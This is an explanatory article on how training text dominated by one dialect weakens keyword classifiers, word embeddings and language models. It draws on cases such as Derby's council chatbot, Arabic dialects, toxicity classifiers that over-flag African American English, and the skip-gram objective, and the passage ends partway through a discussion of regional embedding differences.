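# How dialect variation degrades word embeddings and language models trained on a single dialect

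## What is a dialect, and what does a model learn from text in only one?

A dialect is a variety of a language used in a particular region or by a particular social group, and it differs from other varieties in its words, spelling or grammar. The standard variety is the one that schools, news organisations and public offices use. These institutions also produce much of the text from which software learns a language. Keyword filters, chatbots and translation tools therefore learn mainly the standard variety, but people who write and speak other varieties use them too.

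In July 2025, the BBC Radio Derby presenter Becky Measures, who has a strong Derbyshire accent, phoned Darcie on air. Darcie is the AI assistant that handles first contact by phone and online for the city council in Derby, in the English Midlands. It had recently been upgraded, and it misunderstood her several times. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, names two of the words she used: "mardy", which means moaning or sulky, and "duck", a friendly form of address. In the BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect*, a city councillor cites the two words at a cabinet meeting instead. A phone call also passes through speech recognition, so the presenter's accent may have caused as much of the trouble as her vocabulary. The two words are still useful examples, because Standard English text hardly ever contains "mardy" and constantly uses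 "duck" in another sense.

### Dialects, standard varieties and diglossia

"Standard" describes a variety's social position, not its quality. African American English (AAE), which many but not all African Americans use, is a comprehensive and rule-governed variety (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025, *Data Caricatures*).

Arabic is diglossic, meaning that its speakers use one variety of the language for formal purposes and another for daily life. Linguists usually trace the term "diglossia" to Charles Ferguson's 1959 work. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) dominates education, news and formal writing, while the dialects are the default for conversation and online exchanges (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026, *From FusHa to Folk*). MSA has no native speakers, because children grow up with Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf or Moroccan Arabic and learn the standard later. English is less sharply divided, since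 many people grow up speaking something close to one of its standard varieties.

Dialects differ most visibly in vocabulary. The word for "car" is *sayyaara* in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), *arabiyya* in Egyptian Arabic and *motar* in Gulf Arabic, according to *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (Darwish, Habash and colleagues, 2020). Dialects also differ in spelling. MSA has standard spellings and the Arabic dialects do not, so people in Beirut spell their word for "small", pronounced roughly *zghiri*, in several ways. Some spellings follow the sound and others follow the related MSA word, according to *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (2024). Grammar differs too. In African American English (AAE), "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, whether or not he is driving now.

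Dialects can use the same grammatical constructions at similar rates overall and still often differ in which one they use in a given sentence. In *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026) annotated the structure of the same 1,000 sentences in MSA and in the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. When they counted how often each variety uses each construction, the resulting profiles were 93 to 98% similar. But when they matched individual words across the parallel sentences, the two words in a pair had the same local grammatical configuration only 74% of the time on average, even among pairs whose governing words also matched.

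Text can mix varieties of a language. Arabic speakers often use dialect words and forms when they write or speak Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which makes it hard to tell how much of a corpus is dialect.

### What a system learns from text

A token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word form, however often it occurs. "The duck chased the other duck" has six tokens and four types. For language models, however, a token is a unit produced by a component called the tokenizer, and is often a piece of a word. Developers count these units when they give the size of a training corpus in tokens.

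Word embeddings and language models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. If a corpus contains many sentences like "she was grumpy all morning" and a few like "she was mardy all morning", training will give the two words similar representations because they appear in the same context. This only works if "mardy" appears in the corpus, preferably several times and in informative sentences. A single-dialect corpus, one almost entirely in one variety, may not contain it at all. "Duck" appears thousands of times, but near words like "pond", "feathers" and "orange sauce", so the model learns a well-supported meaning that is wrong when someone in Derby uses the word as a greeting.

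How much this hurts depends on the kind of system. A keyword classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_v w_v \, n_v(x)$$

Here $n_v(x)$ is the number of tokens of type $v$ in the message $x$, and $w_v$ is the weight of that type. A council could send every message with a high enough score to its complaints desk. If no training message contained "mardy", the word has zero weight and doesn't affect where a message goes.

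A word embedding replaces the single weight with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word, and words that appear in similar contexts get nearby vectors. In classic embeddings, each word form has one vector, so "duck" the bird and "duck" the endearment share a vector that mostly reflects whichever meaning is more frequent in the training text.

A language model predicts text token by token, computing a new representation of each token from the surrounding text. It can therefore represent "duck" differently in "all right, duck?" and "roast duck", but only if its training text contained enough greetings of the first kind for it to learn the difference. Using context does little to help a model distinguish senses that are missing from its training text.

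Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions with good answers. For example, the Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 3*, built a family of Arabic-centred models from existing ones, most of which had already been pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. The team added roughly 200 billion tokens of pretraining, three quarters of them from its Arabic-focused sources, and then fine-tuned the models on about 41 billion.

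The objective in pretraining is an average over tokens, so it splits by variety:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_d \pi_d \, L_d(\theta)$$

$L_d$ is the model's average error on variety $d$, and $\pi_d$ is that variety's share of the tokens. A dialect with a share of 0.1% has a thousandth of the weight in the total, so a model can do badly on it with almost no effect on its overall score. The model may still do well on the dialect, because varieties of one language have a great deal in common and what it learns from the standard may also apply to the dialect. Arabic NLP researchers long relied on this. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work, lists among the field's mistakes the belief that MSA resources would carry over to dialects with some adaptation. Recent evaluations still find lower performance on dialects than on MSA.

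### Two kinds of shift

Machine learning researchers have general terms for the mismatch between training and use. Let $x$ be an input, such as a word or a message, and $y$ its right answer. The distribution $P(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

In covariate shift the inputs change and the right answers do not:

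$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a system that sorts grocery orders has learned from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) text, where a tomato is *tamatim*, and a customer in Beirut writes *banadura*. The correct label for *banadura* is "tomato", as it would have been in the training data if the word had appeared there. Only the word's frequency has changed, from almost nothing to common. Adding one word per country would not solve the problem, because Egypt alone has more than one word for tomato, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

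In concept shift the same input has a different right answer:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

Abo Mokh and colleagues give the example of the written form *nktb*, which means "we write" in MSA, Beirut, Cairo and Doha, but "I write" in Tunis and Rabat. A system that has learned only the first meaning will misread "I write" as "we write" in text from Tunis, and no unfamiliar word will signal the error.

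No individual speaker has to change for this to happen. The probability of a meaning, given a word, is an average over the dialects $d$ that the word might come from:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d)$$

Suppose that 99 of every 100 occurrences of *nktb* in the training text come from varieties in which it means "we write". The system learns a probability of 0.01 for "I write", but in Tunis the correct probability is close to 1. The mix of dialects differs between the training text and Tunis, while each dialect's usage, the second factor in the sum, stays the same.

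The line between the two shifts therefore depends on how much of the text a system takes in. For a keyword classifier that looks at *nktb* alone, the Tunisian case is concept shift. A language model gets the whole message, and if the rest is plainly Tunisian, only one reading makes sense. The problem is then that the model has seen few such messages, which is closer to covariate shift. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because more MSA text will not teach a system *banadura* but does no harm, whereas it makes a system more confident in the wrong reading of an isolated *nktb*.

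### How much dialect the training text contains

Much dialect is speech, and speech rarely reaches the web as text. The text that is on the web depends on who publishes. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) estimates that African Americans account for 0.05% of Wikipedia and 6% of news articles, far below their share of the US population. Natural Arabic web text is limited, and much of it is classical, religious or news prose. The Jais Team gives this as one reason for Arabic's weak coverage in open models.

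Developers also have trouble seeing the imbalance, because web corpora sort documents by language and not by place. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to infer a region for each of 30.9 billion documents from its web address, but could do so for only 25.6%. Even a correct region doesn't reliably indicate dialect, since a newspaper in Cairo publishes in Modern Standard Arabic rather than Egyptian Arabic.

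Corpora that separate Arabic varieties contain far more Standard Arabic than dialect. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a collection of web text, has 32.8 billion words of Standard Arabic, 0.84 billion of Moroccan and 0.35 billion of Egyptian. The two dialects make up about 3.5% of the three combined, and no other Arabic dialect is among the collection's 80 largest languages. The same list has more Middle High German, a language of the years 1050 to 1500, than Egyptian Arabic, at 506 million words. That looks like a mistake by the automatic language identifier, which is a reason to treat the small categories with caution.

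A different method gives a larger share. In *AQL-Lite*, Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026) used a classifier to separate MSA from all other text in 325 billion tokens of cleaned Arabic web text. It labeled 275 billion tokens, or 84.6%, as MSA, which leaves about 15% as dialect or mixed text. The two estimates count different things, and both depend on how an automatic classifier labels text that often mixes varieties. Scarcity also varies within countries. Existing datasets contain far less of some Egyptian dialects than of others, according to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026).

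For English, the most careful count is of African American English (AAE). Deas and colleagues ran a classifier over 12 public pretraining corpora and found that documents for which AAE was the most likely label made up a tiny share of each.

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text only) | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
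| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 without its word block list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (estimate from a sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

Even these numbers are probably too high. Three annotators, all native speakers of AAE, checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%, where it was least reliable. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and names of rap artists. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts that did contain AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. On the other hand, the count misses documents that have a passage of AAE inside mostly mainstream prose.

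The two rows for C4 show the effect of its block list, which removes documents that contain any of a set of offensive words. The list cut the whole corpus by about 8% and the documents labelled AAE by 37%. Newer filters use a model to score a text's quality or toxicity, and 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE.

Training data favors American over British English, even though both are prestigious standards. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared American and British spelling, vocabulary and common phrases in six pretraining corpora and put the American share at 72 to 80%. The share was similar in 21 public fine-tuning datasets, where 76% of the forms that differ between the two varieties were American.

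Boukhalfa and colleagues wanted a model of MSA, so they deliberately discarded all text that their classifier did not accept as MSA. The Jais Team removed dialect text by accident, because its list of bad words also matched parts of ordinary words such as *zabūn*, "customer". The team found that a corrected list recovered 76% of the dialect documents that the original had removed. It also had far less natural Arabic text than its planned training required, so it generated much of its dialect text. Two language models translated English conversations into the dialects, and a language model, not a speaker, graded the results for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness.

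## Why do keywords learned in one dialect mislead in another?

A keyword classifier uses the total weight of a text's words to decide whether a label, such as "complaint" or "offensive", applies. In the simplest kind, a person writes a list of words and the program flags every text that contains one of them. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead works out the weights from texts that people have already labelled, and turns the total score into a probability:

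$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\text{score}(x))}}$$

The constant $b$ sets the probability for a text with no weighted words. Training chooses the weights that make the labels in the training texts as probable as possible. For a single keyword that a text either contains or lacks, the weight has a simple form:

$$w = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of texts with the keyword that carry the label, and $p_0$ is the same share among texts without it. If 90% of the texts with the keyword carry the label and 50% of the others do, the weight is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the two shares are equal, the weight is zero.

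The weight therefore reflects how often the word and the label occurred together in the training texts, whatever the reason. It can fail in a new dialect because speakers may not use the word, so its weight is not used (a covariate shift), or because they may use the word in texts where the label applies more or less often than in the training texts (a concept shift).

### When the word is missing

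A test across eleven languages shows the first failure in an extreme form. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) checked two sets of sentences against a list of offensive words. One set was harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because it quoted hate to object to it. The other was hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or open insults. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems, though the paper tests only openly available ones.

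In English, where the list was most complete, it flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. In Arabic it flagged 4.3% of the harmless sentences and missed all of the hateful ones. In Hindi it flagged nothing, because the list was in the native script and the test sentences were in Latin letters, which is how many people type Hindi. A list of hateful words will always do badly on hate that doesn't use them, so the useful comparison is between languages. Across all eleven, the list tended to miss fewer hateful sentences where it flagged more harmless ones (a rank correlation of −0.91).

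These are separate languages, not dialects, but a word list fails in the same way when a dialect has its own vocabulary or its speakers spell one word in several ways, as people in Beirut do with their word for "small". A longer list does not solve the problem. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into the English list, misses fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but the list flagged 70.2% of the harmless sentences.

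### When the word is present but means something else for the label

Suppose a classifier serves speakers of two dialects, A and B. Among A texts that contain a certain keyword, 90% carry the label. Among B texts that contain it, 20% do. Speakers of both dialects use the keyword equally often, and B supplies 5% of the training texts. The classifier has no information about dialect, so it learns from the pool:

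$$P(y=1 \mid \text{keyword}) = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.865$$

With a probability of 86.5%, the classifier applies the label to every text that contains the keyword. It is then wrong whenever such a text does not carry the label:

| Texts with the keyword | Share of the pool | Carry the label | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Dialect B | 5% | 20% | 80% |
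| Both | 100% | 86.5% | 13.5% |

More data in the same proportions would not help, because 86.5% is already the correct answer for the pool, and a million extra texts would only make that estimate more precise. The pooled estimate drops below one half only when B supplies more than four sevenths of the texts (about 57%), and the classifier then gets 90% of A wrong instead.

A classifier that took dialect into account could apply the label in A and withhold it in B. Its error would be 10% in A, 20% in B and 10.5% overall. This would cut the error for speakers of B by 60 percentage points but the overall error by only 3, so developers who train to minimise average error have little reason to look for such a classifier.

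Some of the other words in a text reveal its dialect, but logistic regression can use these clues only in a limited way because it adds up weights. For example, a word that appears only in B texts might get a weight of −3.6. In a text that also contains the keyword, this lowers the odds of the label from 9:1 to 1:4, which is correct for B. But the same −3.6 also applies when the word appears in B texts without the keyword, where it may be badly wrong. To get both cases right, the classifier needs a separate weight for the combination of the two words and enough B texts to learn it.

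### Depression and the word "I"

Psychologists have repeatedly observed that people with more severe depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and some researchers hope to use such signs to detect depression from social media posts. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pattern holds for both Black and White Americans, and found a common word that is informative about depression in one group but not the other.

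The researchers recruited English speakers in the United States who stated their race, completed the PHQ-9 (a standard questionnaire on the severity of depression), and shared their Facebook status updates. They excluded people who had written fewer than 300 words, then matched Black and White participants on age and gender, which left 868 people, half Black and half White. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

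In the sample as a whole, people with higher depression scores used "I" more. When Rai and colleagues analyzed Black and White participants separately, the relationship held only for White participants. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their rate did not change with the severity of their depression. Their usage varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing relationship. Of 23 clusters of negative-emotion words, five, including those about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression among White participants but not among Black participants.

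The team then trained models to predict each person's depression score. One set used counts of words and short phrases, together with word categories and topics. Another used representations from BERT, a 2018 language model. The team trained on one group at a time and tested on held-out people from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

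| Model | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Word features, trained on White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Word features, trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT features, trained on White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT features, trained on Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

In the first row, a correlation of 0.392 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores among White participants, and 0.132 means less than 2% among Black participants. If poor transfer were the only cause, training on Black participants should have fixed the problem, just as training only on dialect B would teach the classifier in the example above to withhold the label. But the correlation was still only 0.126. The words that Rai and colleagues measured seem to carry little information about depression in the Black participants'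 posts, at least for a model that learns from about 400 people.

The researchers recorded participants' self-reported race but did not measure whether they wrote in African American English (AAE), which not all Black Americans use. "I" is also the same word in AAE and in mainstream English. The study is evidence that the link between a word and a label can differ between social groups that share the word, but it doesn't show how much of that difference comes from dialect.

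Rai and colleagues suggested in the paper that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or that it may show in signs they did not examine, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. Rai later told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that the models may need more data from Black participants, or that stigma may keep people from showing signs of depression on social media.

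*Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) disputes the paper's first explanation, arguing that the results may reflect the setting more than the people. Facebook posts are public, many adults regard mental illness as taboo, and Black Americans who expect prejudice have further reason to keep it private. Posts also give a model little context. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and newer models trained on far more varied text might interpret the posts better. De Freitas added that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity, so a single group average may hide much of that variation.

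The point about privacy is the strongest, because it could affect the two groups differently. The point about context explains the gap less well. In the supplement, Rai and colleagues report a median of 10 words per post for Black participants and 11 for White ones, yet the models did much better on the White group. In the paper, they list the reliance on Facebook as a weakness and call for tests on other kinds of language, including speech. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Rai also limited the first explanation to Black participants' social media language, rather than their language in general.

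In a second letter, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) pointed out that the models trained on Black participants did better on White participants than on Black ones, although models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from. Wang thought this cast doubt on the results. But the pattern could also arise if the link between negative words and depression is strong in the White group and weak, but in the same direction, in the Black group. A model trained on Black participants would then learn a weak version of the link, and its predictions would correlate better with the scores of the group in which the link is strong. Wang also objected that the team had used BERT as a fixed source of features, when fine-tuning it usually works better. This is a fair criticism of the BERT results, but it does not explain why simple word counts worked for one group and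 not the other.

The depression scores could also be at fault. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist then at Stony Brook University, told Gupta in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that standard questionnaires may work poorly for some populations, such as Black men. But the supplement cites two earlier studies that found that the PHQ-9 measures depression equivalently across racial groups. The matter is not settled, and *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026) still refers to the difference between Black and White Americans as "emerging evidence".

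### Why toxicity classifiers flagged AAE

The best-documented dialect errors of keyword classifiers occur in toxicity detection, the automatic flagging of hateful or offensive posts. These errors can arise in two ways that are easy to confuse.

If the people who label the training data mistake harmless AAE tweets for insults, the classifier learns their mistake. Even if the labels are all correct, the word associations may still mislead. Researchers often collect training tweets by searching for slurs, which brings in many abusive uses of those words and few friendly ones. The classifier then gives those words a high weight as signs of abuse, even in friendly tweets. Relabelling the data would correct the biased labels but would not add the missing friendly uses.

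Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a strong association between dialect and the labels given to tweets, as well as direct evidence that the labels were biased. They used an automatic tool to estimate how likely each tweet in two large training sets was to be AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one set of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000. The tool recognises AAE by its vocabulary, which includes some of the words that annotators find offensive, so these correlations alone cannot separate the effect of dialect from the effect of those words.

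The team then trained a classifier on each set. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% as abusive, compared with 4.5%.

The first classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This is possible because almost all the AAE tweets in the set were labeled "offensive". With a total error of 5.7% and a false alarm rate of 46.3%, at most about one AAE tweet in eight can have had any other label. A classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would score well, and a developer comparing accuracy by dialect would wrongly conclude that it served AAE speakers better.

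To test the labels, Sap and colleagues paid online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its likely dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% for workers shown the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted about race. The tweets were the same in each case, so the difference must come from how the workers read them, which means at least part of the problem was in the labels. The size of the effect is uncertain because three quarters of the workers reported that they were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

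Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined the role of individual keywords. They trained a logistic regression classifier on word counts from each of five sets of labelled tweets, then applied the classifiers to tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label such as "hate" or "harassment" more often to the AAE group's tweets. One classifier, for example, labelled 17.3% of the AAE group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other group's.

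One reason could be that AAE users write certain keywords more often. A reclaimed form of the n-word, which many Black speakers use in a friendly way, appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE group's tweets, fifteen times the 0.15% rate in the other group's. If speakers of B in the earlier example used the keyword fifteen times as often as speakers of A, they would write 44% of the texts containing it, despite writing only 5% of all texts. The pooled estimate would fall to 59%, so the classifier would still apply the label, but it would be wrong on 41% of the texts with the keyword. About six in seven of those errors would be on texts by speakers of B.

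Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword. For the reclaimed n-word, they expected the gap to reverse, because the word is more likely to be an attack when a White person uses it. The gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear. Both groups' tweets contained the keyword, so other words typical of AAE must have caused the remaining gap by raising the scores. Those words could have acquired their weights from biased labels or from how the tweets were collected, and the experiment does not show which.

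The collection method was a problem. One of the five sets consists of tweets that contained terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary, and only 17% of them were labeled "neither" hateful nor offensive. Even if every label is right, such a set gives a classifier few examples of slurs in harmless sentences. Sabadin and colleagues recount that the four models in the original test of HateCheck, a 2021 test for hate speech detectors, were correct on only about 18 to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. They attribute this to training data that contains plenty of swearing for emphasis and little friendly use of slurs.

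### Do current systems still over-flag dialect?

Many of the classifiers in these early studies are out of date, but recent tests have found similar errors in newer systems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. AAE tweets were also more likely to score above the cut-off for flagging, whatever the cut-off, so adjusting it would not have removed the gap. But Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and did not match them by meaning, so some of the gap may reflect what people were tweeting about. The classifier's documentation now recommends a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

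Comparing matched texts helps separate the effect of dialect from that of content. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used pairs of texts, one in AAE and the other in mainstream English, to test reward models, which score possible answers during a chatbot's training so that it learns to give the answers people prefer. The reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on AAE texts. They also frequently scored AAE texts lower than mainstream ones and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in AAE. While a toxicity filter acts on one post at a time, a biased reward model can affect how the finished chatbot writes to everyone.

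General-purpose language models now also do some toxicity detection. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three of them rate texts in 60 varieties from 10 groups of languages. The ratings were sensitive to dialect, and the models' agreement with human raters was even weaker than their consistency across dialects. A system could therefore treat dialects alike and still judge all of them badly.

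The most direct recent evidence concerns reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, four content moderation systems and Perspective, an older toxicity scorer that its operator is retiring, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community concerned had judged each post as reclaimed or derogatory.

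Agreement between the systems and the community was close to chance. The systems' scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, were between −0.10 and 0.30 over all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

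The comparison may be partly unfair. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, which makes a friendly reading more likely. Some of the moderation systems also report only whether a text is harmful, so Chance and Chang had to count every harmful verdict as "derogatory". Both would make the systems look too strict. Strictness alone should not push agreement below chance, though, because a system that was too strict but could tell derogatory posts from reclaimed ones would still flag the derogatory ones more often. Most systems could not make this distinction for the n-word.

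Sabadin and colleagues found that larger moderation models do better than small ones but still react to surface form. They tested three guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe messages, on the same harmless and hateful sentences they used to test the word list. The smallest flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs. The model that best separated the two sets in English scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one 87% of the time. Individual native speakers reached 99% on a comparable measure. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech on social media.

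The systems in these studies are older or much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't show how often those models misjudge AAE. They do suggest that better instructions have mixed effects. Chance and Chang's added definitions improved the results of four systems and made two others worse. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, they added a policy statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its score for correctly identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which made the model more likely to let real abuse through.

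## What goes wrong when word embeddings from one dialect meet another?

Word embeddings give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Unlike a keyword classifier, a classifier that takes these vectors as input can apply what it learns about "grumpy" to "mardy", even if none of its labelled messages contained "mardy".

Word embeddings come from a corpus and reflect how its writers use words. If a dialect word is missing from the corpus, it has no vector. If several dialects share a word, its vector may fit only the corpus's dialect. If developers pool text from many dialects, the word may get a vector that blends its meanings and mostly reflects the most common one.

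### How skip-gram learns a vector

The best-known way to learn embeddings is skip-gram, part of Google's word2vec software. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram as the task of predicting the words near a given word.

Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. It uses $v_w$ when $w$ is the word in the middle and $u_w$ when $w$ is a neighbour. Both start as arbitrary numbers. The program then moves through the corpus one word at a time and looks at the words within a fixed distance. In "she was mardy all morning", with a distance of two, the neighbours of "mardy" are "she", "was", "all" and "morning". The model's probability for a neighbour $o$ of the word $w$ is

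$$p(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{x} \exp(u_x \cdot v_w)}$$

The dot product $u_o \cdot v_w$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts all the vectors to maximise the average log probability of the real neighbours in a corpus of $T$ words:

$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\,\sum_{o \in C_t} \log p(o \mid w_t)$$

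Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ in the corpus, and $C_t$ is the list of its neighbours.

Computing the denominator for every pair would be very slow, because a vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of words. Mikolov and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour $o$, the program draws $k$ random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$ and trains the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It maximises

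$$\log \sigma(u_o \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_{n_i} \cdot v_w), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Differentiating this with respect to $v_w$ gives the change that one training step makes, where $\eta$ is a small step size:

$$v_w \leftarrow v_w + \eta\left[\bigl(1-\sigma(u_o \cdot v_w)\bigr)\,u_o - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(u_{n_i} \cdot v_w)\,u_{n_i}\right]$$

Each training step moves the word's vector towards the vector of a real neighbour and away from those of the random words. "Mardy" and "grumpy" have many of the same neighbours, so their vectors move in similar directions and end up close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

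Word2vec also includes CBOW, which reverses skip-gram by predicting the middle word from its neighbours. Skip-gram tends to produce better vectors from small corpora, according to *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013).

### Words that have no vector

Skip-gram changes $v_w$ only when $w$ occurs in the corpus. A word that never appears would keep its arbitrary starting values, so developers leave it out of the vocabulary. They also remove rare words, because a few sentences are too little to learn from. Mikolov and colleagues trained on a billion words of news and dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times.

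Such a cut-off removes more words from a dialect than from the standard variety. Suppose a dialect supplies 0.1% of a billion-word corpus, or one million words. A word that its speakers use three times per million words will appear about three times, and a cut-off of five removes it. A word used equally often in the standard variety appears about 3,000 times.

When a message contains a word without a vector, programs usually skip the word or use one shared vector for all unknown words. In "he's been mardy since lunch", either choice discards the word that describes his mood. A later method, fastText, also learns vectors for pieces of words, so it can build a vector for a word that wasn't in its training text. This works well when the new word is a known word with a different spelling or ending, but badly for "mardy", whose pieces also occur in "hardy" and "tardy". Current language models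 also split unfamiliar words into pieces, using a tokenizer, so they seldom lack a vector for a word, though the vector may still carry little information.

### Vectors that carry the training dialect's meaning

A common word always gets a vector, but the corpus determines what the vector represents. This follows from the objective. Collect all the terms that have $w$ in the middle, let $N_w$ be their number, and let $\hat{P}(o \mid w)$ be the share of them in which the neighbour is $o$. Their sum is

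$$N_w \sum_o \hat{P}(o \mid w)\,\log p(o \mid w)$$

This sum is largest when $p(o \mid w)$ equals $\hat{P}(o \mid w)$ for every $o$. At best, then, the method reproduces how often each neighbour occurs near $w$ in the corpus, and with a few hundred numbers per word it can only approximate that. More text of the same kind therefore makes the vector for "duck" more accurate for that corpus, but doesn't make it more useful for interpreting "duck" as a greeting in Derby.

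Dunn (2023), in *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces*, measured how much the dialect of a corpus affects word embeddings. He built four English corpora of a billion words each, half web pages and half tweets, from North America, Europe (the UK and Ireland), Africa and South Asia, and trained fastText skip-gram vectors on each. Training on the same text in a different order changes the vectors slightly, so Dunn shuffled each corpus and retrained five times to see how much of the variation was noise. For each of 16,812 words, he compared the 50 nearest words in one set of vectors with the 50 nearest in another.

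Two sets of embeddings trained on text from the same region shared 71.5 to 74.1% of their nearest words on average, but two sets from different regions shared only 19.7 to 26.8%. North America and Europe were the most similar pair. Between those two regions, "daft" and "posh" had no nearest words in common, while "twelve" had 77% in common.

These figures overstate the differences in meaning, because the regions also differ in what people write about and which names they mention. Dunn found that names varied most and that concrete words varied more than abstract ones. He suggests that cookies, for instance, are different things in different places. Grammatical words such as "of" were far more stable. A system built on North American vectors will still often link a word to different words than British or Indian usage would, but an overlap of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of the word's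 meaning differs.

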